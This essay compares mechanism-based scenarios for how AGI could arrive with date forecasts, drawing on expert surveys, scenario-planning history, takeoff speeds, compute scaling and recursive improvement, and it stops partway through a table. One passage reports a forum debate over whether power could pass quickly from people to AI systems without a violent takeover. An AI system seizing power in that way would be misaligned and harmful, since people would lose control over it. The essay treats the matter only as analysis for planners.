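# Mechanism-based scenarios for paths to AGI as an alternative to predicting a date

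## What date forecasts and mechanism-based scenarios are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs most cognitive work at or above human level. Most published work on the future of AGI forecasts when it will arrive, usually as a probability by a given year, such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2035". A smaller body of work describes what could bring AGI about, typically without giving a year. One such scenario is that compute scaling stalls but progress continues through the automation of AI research. Compute scaling means making AI more capable by using more computing power ("compute"), either in training or when the model runs.

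Suppose an official must decide in 2026 whether to found a national institute for testing AI systems, which would need six years to hire its staff and equip itself. If she trusts the forecast date, she learns that the institute is at least as likely as not to be operating before AGI exists, but not what its staff should watch. She learns from the statement about scaling and research that a slump in data-centre construction would not mean that AGI was no longer a concern. She also learns that she should watch the research departments of AI companies, because progress would come from there, but not whether AGI is three years away or thirty.

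The two statements also have to be checked in different ways. If 2035 passes without AGI, the forecaster was not wrong, since she gave that outcome a 50% chance. A critic would need many of her forecasts, all with known outcomes, to check whether the things she rates at 50% happen about half the time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has such a record for AGI. Events can contradict the statement about scaling and research more directly. If capabilities keep climbing as developers add computing power, scaling has not stalled. If AI systems take over most AI research and progress slows anyway, automation has not sustained it. But the statement has no deadline, so the person making it can always reply that the stall is still to come. Someone who offers it as one possibility among several claims only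 that it could happen, and that weaker claim can hold even if events take another course.

### The basic terms

A date forecast, often called a timeline in the field, states when AGI will arrive, either as a year or as a probability distribution over years. In a review of AGI forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a target close to AGI, by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. The two targets sound alike, but the answers are 69 years apart, so a forecast date means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

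The event also has stages. In their review, Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it has measurable effects on society. The gaps can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the gaps will be as long as before. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

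Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by the size of its effect rather than by its level of ability, as AGI is, so a system with large gaps in its abilities might still qualify if it remade an economy. Zershaaneh Qureshi took TAI as the target in *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (2025), published by Convergence Analysis, and she counts AGI among the levels of capability that might qualify. Convergence Analysis had already argued for this milestone in *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, because it has a wide but well-defined scope, directs attention to effects on society and does not depend on any one form of AI. Although TAI is defined by its effect on society, Qureshi considers when such systems first arrive in a laboratory, not when they are deployed.

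A mechanism is a causal process that raises AI capabilities, such as compute scaling. Another mechanism is direct recursive improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so produce AI systems that are better at it. Indirect recursive improvement is a feedback loop that runs through society, such as when a company earns money from its AI and spends it on more compute. A bottleneck is an input or limit that slows or stops a mechanism. For example, developers may run short of training data, electricity or investors.

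Nobody knows which mechanisms will work or how strongly, and scenarios represent this uncertainty as parameters. A parameter is an uncertain factor that can take several values, either a quantity, such as the number of years until TAI, or a choice among a few options. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, made each of its parameters a yes-or-no question with a test for the answer. Its parameter for automated AI research is "yes" if AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them to do so.

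A scenario describes a future by giving each parameter one value. Corin Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, similarly defines it as a combination of parameters set to particular values, and adds that authors often include a narrative. Scenarios built from the same parameters form a scenario set, and their shared parameters make them comparable. If one parameter is whether compute scaling stalls and the other is whether research automation takes hold, the set has four scenarios. Progress may come from both scaling and automation, from scaling alone, from automation alone (the example at the start), or from neither, in which case it slows unless something else drives it.

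Not all scenarios are mechanism-based. The economist Anton Korinek, whose work Katzke discusses, varied only the date of AGI and got three scenarios: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. These are useful for asking what an economy would need in each case, but they don't describe how AGI would come about, as a mechanism-based scenario does.

### Plausible and probable

Scenario writers usually claim that their scenarios are plausible, meaning that nothing known rules them out. A probable event has a high chance of happening, and a chance is a number, or at least a rough position on a scale.

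Suppose a commuter lists what could close the bridge on her route next winter: a flood, a strike, a ship hitting a pier, or cracks found during an inspection. All four are plausible because she knows nothing that rules them out. But she can't tell from the list whether the chance of a closure is 2% or 40%. To estimate that, she would need information about frequencies or the strength of the evidence, such as how often comparable bridges have closed or how high the river already is.

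Plausibility also depends on who is judging, since people know different things and weigh them differently. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges this about its own selection. It discarded combinations of parameters that its staff found implausible, and used internal debate and outside experts to catch judgements that others would not share. These checks make the procedure more careful, but plausibility is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

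### Scenario sets, single stories and simulations

The word "scenario" can also mean a single detailed story about the future. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe one course of events in which AI systems automate AI research and capabilities then rise fast. They first wrote an ending in which the race between developers continues, then a more hopeful one. The second ending does not make the work a scenario set in the sense used above, because both branches start from roughly the same premises, and a set built on mechanisms varies those premises. They acknowledge that much of the story is guesswork, informed by background research, expert interviews and trend extrapolation.

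Sarma and colleagues report two views of such detailed scenarios. Defenders say that critics of a scenario with stated milestones have to name the step they do not believe, while sceptics say that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance (0.9^10). This is a reason not to read a detailed scenario as a prediction, but the scenario can still be used to find out which step people dispute. A scenario with only two or three fixed parameters commits its author to much less, but it gives the reader a less concrete picture.

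Simulations also model mechanisms, but they produce dates. The best-known is the Biological Anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. She started with a biological quantity, such as the computing power of the human brain or the computation a person performs over a lifetime, and used it to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. She then projected how much computation developers would be able to use in each future year. The forecast date is when the projected supply reaches the estimated need. Because both are uncertain, the model produces a distribution of dates, with a median of around 2050. In 2022, after algorithms had become more efficient faster than she had assumed, Cotra moved her median to around 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. It has numerical parameters for how readily AI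 can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how much more efficient training becomes.

A simulation of this sort needs a number for every parameter, including those that nobody can measure. Sarma and colleagues find that modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the resulting dates by decades. A scenario can use looser descriptions, but it doesn't produce a date. In one of Qureshi's scenarios, automated research is simply "strong enough to sustain current rates of capabilities progress", and she does not have to state what share of the work machines would do.

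### From nuclear war to AI

Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn and his associates at RAND in the 1950s, who showed the US Air Force alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. Kahn borrowed the word "scenario" from theatre and film, where it means a synopsis of the plot. He used scenarios to show that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some desirable and some not.

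Kahn set out the method in *The Year 2000*, his 1967 book with Anthony Wiener. The chapter on method, the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Analysts use it to find the branching points where critical choices matter. The chapter states explicitly that scenarios are not for prediction. It treats plausibility as a great virtue but warns against considering only the most plausible or probable course, because events regularly turn out in ways that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. These two pieces of advice are in tension, and Kahn and Wiener leave it to the analyst to balance them.

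The oil company Shell brought the method into business. Its 1965 planning system looked six years ahead and assumed "more of the same". Internal studies then suggested that the oil market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers, with sharp price breaks. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recounts what followed. Pierre Wack and his fellow planners at Shell's French company, where Kahn's work had attracted interest, combined two uncertainties into four scenarios. The uncertainties were whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil regime or keep it. This is the simplest form of scenario set. The planners were disappointed because it yielded only obvious and conflicting strategies, but they learned to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. Shell decided to try scenarios in 1971 and recommended them to the whole group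 in 1973.

Wack's example of something already settled is a heavy monsoon on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, anyone who knows the river can say that the effects will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Knowing the mechanism is enough to predict dates here because every element that matters is fixed. Wack held that, strictly speaking, forecasting is possible only in such cases. Some inputs to AGI, such as data centres under construction, are known years ahead, but others, such as the effect of automating research, are not.

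The article credits the method with preparing Shell's managers for the 1973 oil crisis, "if not the timing". This is a favourable account of a programme that Wack himself directed. A later article in the Harvard Business Review (2013) says more cautiously that he and his colleagues had foreseen the decade's turmoil "to some extent", and that planning of Shell's kind was never really about predicting the future.

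Writers on AI adopted this approach gradually. According to Sarma and colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software, as a pathway to AGI in 2008, and Bostrom compared several pathways in 2014. Through the 2010s authors also distinguished a slow takeoff, in which progress stays continuous and observable, from a fast one, in which capabilities jump faster than outsiders can follow. In 2024 Convergence Analysis built a research programme, AI Clarity, around scenario planning, to explore possible pathways of AI development and test strategies against them. The institute presented this as a complement to forecasting. RAND, where Kahn had started, returned to the subject in 2026 with the review by Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma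 and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact dates to plan around.

Qureshi's February 2025 report came out of the AI Clarity programme. Her earlier survey, Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, compared other people's date predictions. The 2025 report instead describes seven scenarios for how a short timeline could come about. Five of them rely on compute scaling, recursive improvement or both, and she does not single out any of the seven as especially likely.

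All seven scenarios end in TAI by 2035. Qureshi doesn't predict an arrival date, but she looked only for routes that fit within ten years. Her set therefore leaves out futures in which every mechanism stalls and TAI arrives in 2060 or never, though these may be just as plausible. The scenarios show how TAI could arrive by 2035, and they are all fast because of how she selected them, not because of any evidence about AI.

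## Deciding whether to describe paths or to give a date

Most readers first want to know when AGI will arrive, and scenarios without dates leave that out. Researchers who use such scenarios argue that the available dates are unreliable, that there is no agreed threshold for AGI that a date could refer to, that the right response depends on how AGI comes about, and that planners often prepare for events without knowing how likely they are. There are serious objections to each argument, and some of them apply to scenarios as much as to dates.

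### Dates are unreliable

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 round drew 2,778 participants who had published at six leading AI venues, about four times as many as the previous round. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group asked some participants about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which becomes possible when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

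An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues report median dates of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. Respondents gave a 10% chance of the first by 2027 and of the second by 2037. The wording therefore moved the 10% date by ten years and the median by about 70 years. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was inconsistent, but two groups from the same pool should not differ that much about nearly the same event. Perhaps the word "automation" made people think of companies replacing their workers, which takes longer than building the machines.

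AI Impacts ran a fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence is now 2042. In 2016 it was 2061, so the expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18. The date for automating all occupations is now 2098, 56 years after the date for high-level machine intelligence, and the researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the two differ. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited answered. The researchers also think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less research than they used to.

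Forecasting platforms react faster, but their dates have moved at least as much. Sarma and colleagues found that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, where thousands of users submit predictions, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median fell from 2041 to 2031 in the year after February 2023 and has since risen by about two years. Individual forecasters have also reversed direction. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

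Better methods have not resolved the disagreements between forecasters. Katzke, in his work for Convergence Analysis, describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about the risks from AI. Katzke sees a deeper difficulty in the lack of a base rate. Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but there are no past transitions to advanced AI to count.

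These facts show that a planner should not rely on a particular year, but they don't show that she should turn to mechanisms instead, because experts disagree about those too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, and they expected AI systems to turn gradually from assistants into autonomous developers of AI. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether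 current methods are enough to reach AGI. Of these, 52.4% thought a fundamental breakthrough is necessary, 19.4% thought current methods suffice, and 26.2% thought they might. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the researchers disagreed about the kind of question that a mechanism-based scenario has to answer.

A scenario writer doesn't have to settle a dispute about what AGI requires. She can write a separate scenario for each answer, whereas a combined date averages over them. Suppose half of a panel expects AGI in 2030 because scaling suffices, and the other half expects it in 2060 because someone must first invent a new approach. The mean is 2045, a year nobody on the panel expects. Two scenarios would keep both dates and the reason for each.

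Forecasts of a date also depend on disputed mechanisms. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says recursive self-improvement could bring the date forward, though he calls the speed of that process one of the biggest blank spots in his model. He also says AGI could come later if computing power runs short from about 2028 or if AI systems can't learn continuously on the job. Much of the 18-year spread between his early and late dates comes from not knowing which mechanisms will work. Forecasters who dislike scenarios because the mechanisms are in dispute therefore have the same problem with their own forecasts, although a date makes it harder to see.

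The unreliability of predicted dates makes only a fairly modest case for using scenarios instead. Scenarios show where we are ignorant about AGI, but they don't remove that ignorance, and dates still have some value. Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as the least reliable kind of evidence, but they regard the shift towards earlier years in surveys, prediction platforms and models as a real signal. That signal is probably weaker than the number of methods suggests because, as they also note, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and can make the same mistakes.

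### AGI has no agreed threshold

A forecast of when AGI will arrive needs an identifiable event. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. In the Cybernews survey a few weeks later, 22.3% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, and 3.9% said that it never would. The survey defined AGI for everyone as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. The researchers disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived even though they had the same definition and were looking at the same systems.

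One reason to describe paths rather than give a date is that abilities develop unevenly. A system may write expert code and fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have tried to measure progress by testing AI in ten areas of human cognition, such as memory and reasoning. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These scores are useful for comparing systems, but not for predicting how long the remaining 43 points will take, and the last few could be the hardest.

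Some critics deny that AGI is a milestone at all. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible target for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and its use had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI would have neither property. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the economy and on power, but they have to define it by what the system can do. The effects also depend on whether companies build useful products around the system, retrain staff and reorganise work, and on what the law allows. So nobody can tell on the day a system appears whether it will transform society, and a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives a government or business nothing to act on. On the pace of these later steps, Sarma and colleagues cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades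 to transform economies.

Sarma and colleagues accept part of this criticism but argue that uneven abilities do not make every definition of AGI incoherent. If AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, then a system with gaps is not yet AGI. They would keep forecasting, but would require forecasters to state exactly what they are predicting and to follow several abilities separately. Their argument about the definition seems right, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point, which is that meeting the definition might change nothing on the day it happens.

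Scenario writers can't adopt the critics' argument unchanged, because a path to AGI needs an end point too. In her scenarios, Qureshi dates transformative AI from its first appearance in a laboratory, before it has affected society. If the critics are right, an observer in that laboratory could not know at the time that the scenario had come true, and might have to wait twenty years to find out.

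Some parts of a scenario don't depend on the end point, though. People could confirm or reject the claim that "automated research keeps progress going after compute scaling stalls" without agreeing on a definition of AGI. A vague threshold undermines the whole of a date forecast, since the date is when the threshold is crossed, but it undermines only the last step of a scenario.

### The right response depends on the path

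Imagine that someone reliable told every government that AGI would arrive in 2032. They would still not know what to prepare for.

It would matter which system came first. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could outperform people at most paid work without being able to form and pursue its own goals, an ability that raises additional safety problems. Dangerous abilities in hacking or biology could also appear well before AGI on any definition. An agency that planned for AGI in 2032 might be years late in preparing for a system that could help someone design a pathogen.

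Who had the system would also matter. A developer might keep it in-house for legal or strategic reasons. The first public product would then come later and might not reveal what the company could already do. A government that expected to regulate a product on the market would have no product to regulate until then.

The paths differ most in how much warning they give. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a gradual takeoff in 2018 as one in which the world economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which governments would notice. In a rapid takeoff, AI systems automate AI research and compress years of progress into months, possibly inside the laboratories before the economy changes much. Some people expect bottlenecks in hardware or ideas to persist, so that a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates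 AI research and AI that far exceeds people in nearly everything. AGI could arrive in 2032 on any of these paths, but an official would have years of visible change beforehand on the first, almost none on the second, and a long interval afterwards in which to adapt on the third.

Whether an early date is good news depends on other parameters. Katzke illustrates this with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Considered separately, AGI in 20 years seems better than AGI in five, and easy alignment seems better than hard. But if alignment is easy, advanced AI might bring more benefit than harm, and people might prefer to have it sooner.

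To use a list of paths, a planner needs to find out which one she is on while she still has options. This is hardest, and matters most, if progress accelerates inside a few companies, because outsiders will have little evidence of it until the companies decide to release something. The list still gives her a reason to ask for access to the laboratories beforehand, although she may not get it.

### Planners prepare without settled odds

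Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way. They think a contingency deserves a plan if it is plausible, has serious consequences and makes heavy demands on those who have to respond, especially when nobody has prepared for it. This is why they advise using forecasts to structure scenarios.

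They also object that even an accurate forecast may not help someone decide what to do. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether she could change that chance. Conditional forecasts would help her more, such as forecasts of how soon AI might automate most AI research with and without government restrictions on the supply of chips. To ask for these, she first has to distinguish the possible paths, which scenarios can help her do. Katzke likewise recommends scenarios partly as a way to find the right questions to forecast.

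The defence analogy works best when the contingencies are few and preparing for one also helps with others. Some preparations for AGI fit this. Staff who can evaluate AI systems would be useful whether AGI came in 2030 through scaling or in 2050 through a new approach. But strict safety rules on the strongest models, imposed soon, make sense mainly if AGI is near. If it is not, they may burden small companies and open research for no benefit. Sarma and colleagues admit that anyone who only compares the damage from a catastrophe with the cost of preparing can justify almost any spending. To set a limit, a planner needs some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, which a list of plausible scenarios does not provide. Katzke similarly concedes that most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone eventually has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

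### Lead time still decides what can be done

A planner might still want a date, even if she accepts that the path determines the right response and that she can prepare without exact odds. A country with fifteen years to prepare has options that a country with two does not. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Qureshi's scenarios leave the exact year open, but she also regards the time until advanced AI as critical to which threats people will face, how large those threats will be and which strategies suit them. Her decision to limit the scenarios to ten years reflects this, because focusing on short timelines already organises the study by date.

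This objection seems to deserve more weight than defenders of scenarios usually give it, but it requires less precision than date forecasts appear to offer. The six-year testing institute would open in 2032 if the official founded it in 2026. Alexander's figures imply a chance of between 25% and 50% that AGI arrives before then. The 2023 survey's figures imply a chance of between 10% and 50% for high-level machine intelligence. These ranges are wide and concern two different events. But if even a 10% risk of being late would lead her to found the institute now and try to open part of it early, a better forecast within those ranges would not change her decision.

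A few years' difference in the date sometimes matters. Sarma and colleagues say that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is of limited operational consequence. That is true of the six-year institute, which would be late in both cases, but a programme that could start in 2026 and finish in 2029 would be in time only for the later date. How precise a date has to be depends on how long the project takes, so a planner should start by asking which of her projects a plausible change in the date would save or ruin.

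Dates can also help people coordinate. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a baseline for the semiconductor industry's planning. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace. A widely shared date for AGI could help governments and safety researchers time their work. It could also bring AGI closer by attracting money and talent. Scenarios without dates are less suited to either role.

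### Whether scenarios can be wrong

Forecasters also object that scenarios are unfalsifiable and therefore unscientific. Someone who makes many numerical forecasts can score them and learn from the scores, but someone who offers four scenarios without probabilities seems impossible to prove wrong.

Well before the current surveys, defenders of scenario planning argued that a number does not make a forecast rigorous, and that an expert who names a year on an online form without much thought adds false precision to a guess. They argued that describing how AGI would come about at least makes her consider how hardware, software and research depend on each other. Scoring improves forecasters only when results arrive soon enough to learn from, which won't happen for a question about 2050, whichever method they use. The defenders therefore recommend recording numerical forecasts for the near future,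 where they can be checked, and using scenarios for the rest.

Another suggestion is to keep scenarios short. A planner describes several scenarios for the next 10 to 15 years, then asks what could follow each one in the 10 to 15 years after that. The early scenarios can be compared with events within a career. However, the number of sequences grows quickly. If there are four scenarios for the first period and each can continue in four ways in the next, three periods give 64 sequences. Some of these merge, since slow progress followed by fast progress may lead to the same situation as the reverse order.

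The case for scenarios rests mostly on the weakness of long-range forecasts. This defence is incomplete, because a sceptic can accept that weakness and conclude that neither method works that far ahead. Supporters point out that planners in fields such as climate and energy rely more on scenarios the further ahead they look. That may show that scenarios suit deep uncertainty, or only that people dislike making predictions that can embarrass them. A better defence is to state in advance what would count against each scenario, so that others can see if the set is wrong. Without such statements, the criticism that scenarios let people avoid being proved wrong is largely correct.

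AI forecasters on the forum LessWrong have also argued about whether concrete scenarios make disagreements clearer. One side says possible futures get harder to map the further ahead they are, so a detailed story about a distant year misleads readers, who take it for a confident prediction even when its author isn't confident in it. The other side agrees that distant futures are harder to map but writes stories anyway, arguing that people reason better about a specific case and that trying to write one often exposes a missing step. For example, one participant doubted that power could pass quickly from people to AI systems without a violent takeover, because he couldn't come up with a story of it that made sense to him. He wanted someone who disagreed to write one.

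He added that scenarios would not resolve the whole dispute, because the two sides also gave different odds to some technical possibilities, such as a runaway improvement of AI through better algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. A scenario about that possibility would help each side understand the other but would not change the odds they gave. So scenarios seem more useful for disagreements about how something could happen than about how likely it is. The worry about false confidence applies mainly to single scenarios. A reader who sees four is less likely to think that the author expects any one of them, although she may still assume that nothing outside the four can happen.

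### Choosing for a particular decision

Whether to give a date or describe paths depends on what someone has to decide. A rough date is enough if a project would be the same on every path and only its timing is undecided. For decisions about what to build, watch or restrict, a date adds little until the paths are clear.

Many decisions, such as how to support workers who lose their jobs to AI, need both a description of paths and an estimate of dates. Sarma and colleagues would let governments adjust this support as they observe the effects on employment, which depend more on how AI spreads through the economy than on when AGI first exists. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in under three years, and a 50% chance that this will take under ten. But unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take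 years to legislate and set up, so a government that waited for layoffs before starting would be too late if the change took under three years.

| Decision | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| When to start a project that takes years, such as a testing institute | A rough date | The work is much the same on every path, so the question is whether it will finish in time |
| Whether to rely on limits on computing power | Paths | Limits work best if compute drives progress, and less well if better algorithms do |
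| What to monitor, and where to ask for access | Paths | Rapid progress may show up in company laboratories long before it shows up in the economy |
| How soon to impose strict safety rules on the strongest models | Both | The date affects the urgency, and the path determines which systems and companies the rules should cover |
| How to prepare support for displaced workers | Both | Legislation takes years, and the need depends on how fast AI spreads |
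| Whether to train government staff to evaluate AI systems | Neither, to begin with | The skills are useful on every path and at every plausible date |

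## Listing the mechanisms and what could stop each one

A planner who needs paths rather than a date has to start by listing the processes that could produce AGI. For each one, she needs to know how it raises capabilities, what it depends on and what could stop it. Qureshi concentrates on compute scaling and on direct and indirect recursive improvement, but also allows for a new approach to building AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind add large collectives of AI systems to the list.

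### Compute scaling

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text and adjusting its internal numbers when it is wrong. More computing power lets them use a larger model and more data, so the model picks up subtler patterns. Performance has improved with computing power along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. If the curves hold for long enough, developers could reach AGI mainly by building larger data centres.

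Qureshi splits the argument that this could produce transformative AI by 2035 into two premises. Compute must remain the main driver of progress in language models, and the compute available for training must grow fast enough. Either premise can fail alone. Developers might have all the chips they want but find that more training no longer helps much, or they might have a method that works but be unable to pay for the training run.

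*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) separates the recent growth in "effective compute" into three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Together, the three factors multiply effective compute about 11-fold a year, rounded down to tenfold in the paper. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. If spending stayed flat while the other two trends continued, it would grow 4.5-fold a year, or about three million-fold in ten years.

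Spending looks the hardest of these trends to sustain. If it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will rise nearly a hundredfold in five years, so a company that spends $10 billion on hardware now would be spending almost $1 trillion by then.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how AI capability rises with training compute. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The estimate implies that models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The relationship has stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute, which supports the premise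 that compute drives progress. But newer models also tend to use better algorithms, so compute may not account for all of the gain, and nobody knows how many points AGI would require.

A shortage of data is the most familiar objection to that premise. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade. Models can generate more text, but training repeatedly on unfiltered output can make them worse. Developers get better results if they let a model search for good answers, keep the ones that pass a check and train the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in a similar way, by playing against itself. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Its value is less clear for business strategy, where nobody may know for years whether an answer was right.

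Another objection is that current language models lack some ability that more compute can't supply. If so, progress depends on better algorithms.

Compute might also grow too slowly. Data centres need electricity, chips and sites, and large training runs need fast connections between thousands of chips, which may otherwise sit idle waiting for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Even so, they put recent growth in the world's stock of AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year, so these obstacles had not yet stopped that growth.

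Developers can also put more compute into running a model. In 2024 OpenAI trained an existing model further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct chains of reasoning. The resulting model, o1, became steadily more accurate on coding problems as OpenAI let it reason for longer. Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates to roughly compare the benefits of using compute for training and for running models. They estimate that, for research work, one more point on the capabilities index helps about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of a model.

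A developer pays for training once, but pays for run-time compute every time someone uses the model. If AGI depended on very long reasoning, the first system might be too expensive for most work. It might not stay that expensive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

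### Indirect recursive improvement

Qureshi divides indirect recursive improvement into economic, scientific and political loops, all of which can run even if people do all the AI research. In the economic loop, income from AI or money from investors pays for more compute. This loop fails if customers won't pay more for better models, or if the AI company can't buy chips without driving up their price too far.

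Economists measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1%. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises revenue by 0.5%, and 1% more compute raises capability by 1.2%. If compute grows in proportion to revenue, an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The loop more than doubles the original gain, but it could keep progress going by itself only if the product of the elasticities, here 0.6, were above 1.

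Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates inside AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year. But investors, rather than customers, pay for most of the companies' spending, so the loop depends on expectations and could break if investors lost confidence, even while the models were improving. The economy-wide version is harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

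In the scientific loop, AI improves the tools and methods used to develop more AI. For example, it might help engineers design a more efficient chip, which makes the next model cheaper to train. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better programs, has already improved circuits in production chips. However, someone still has to manufacture the chips, and AI can't shorten that step as easily as design.

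In the political loop, governments and companies see what AI can do, fear that a rival will pull ahead, and invest more in it or relax the rules. The loop could reverse if a serious accident, or a public that blames AI for lost jobs, led governments to restrict development. Genewein and colleagues treat deliberate slowdown as one of the main possible bottlenecks, though they think economic and military competition might override it.

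Even if AI systems took over AI research, they would still depend on these loops for chips, electricity and permission to operate. Qureshi expects direct recursive improvement to level off without them.

### Direct recursive improvement

Direct recursive improvement starts when AI systems can do most of the work of an AI researcher or engineer, so a developer can run many copies of them to build the next generation. The developer needs enough compute to run the copies and their experiments, and a reliable way to tell whether each new system is an improvement.

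Whether progress speeds up depends on how fast research gets harder. The usual way to model this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published a model of innovation in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the algorithmic efficiency of software, and L is research effort. The left side is the rate at which software improves. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

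L grows only as fast as companies can hire when the researchers are human, but if they are automated, better software can itself supply more research effort. If L grows in step with A, replacing L with A and dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ/β exceeds 1, because each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | β | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
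|---|---|---|---|---|
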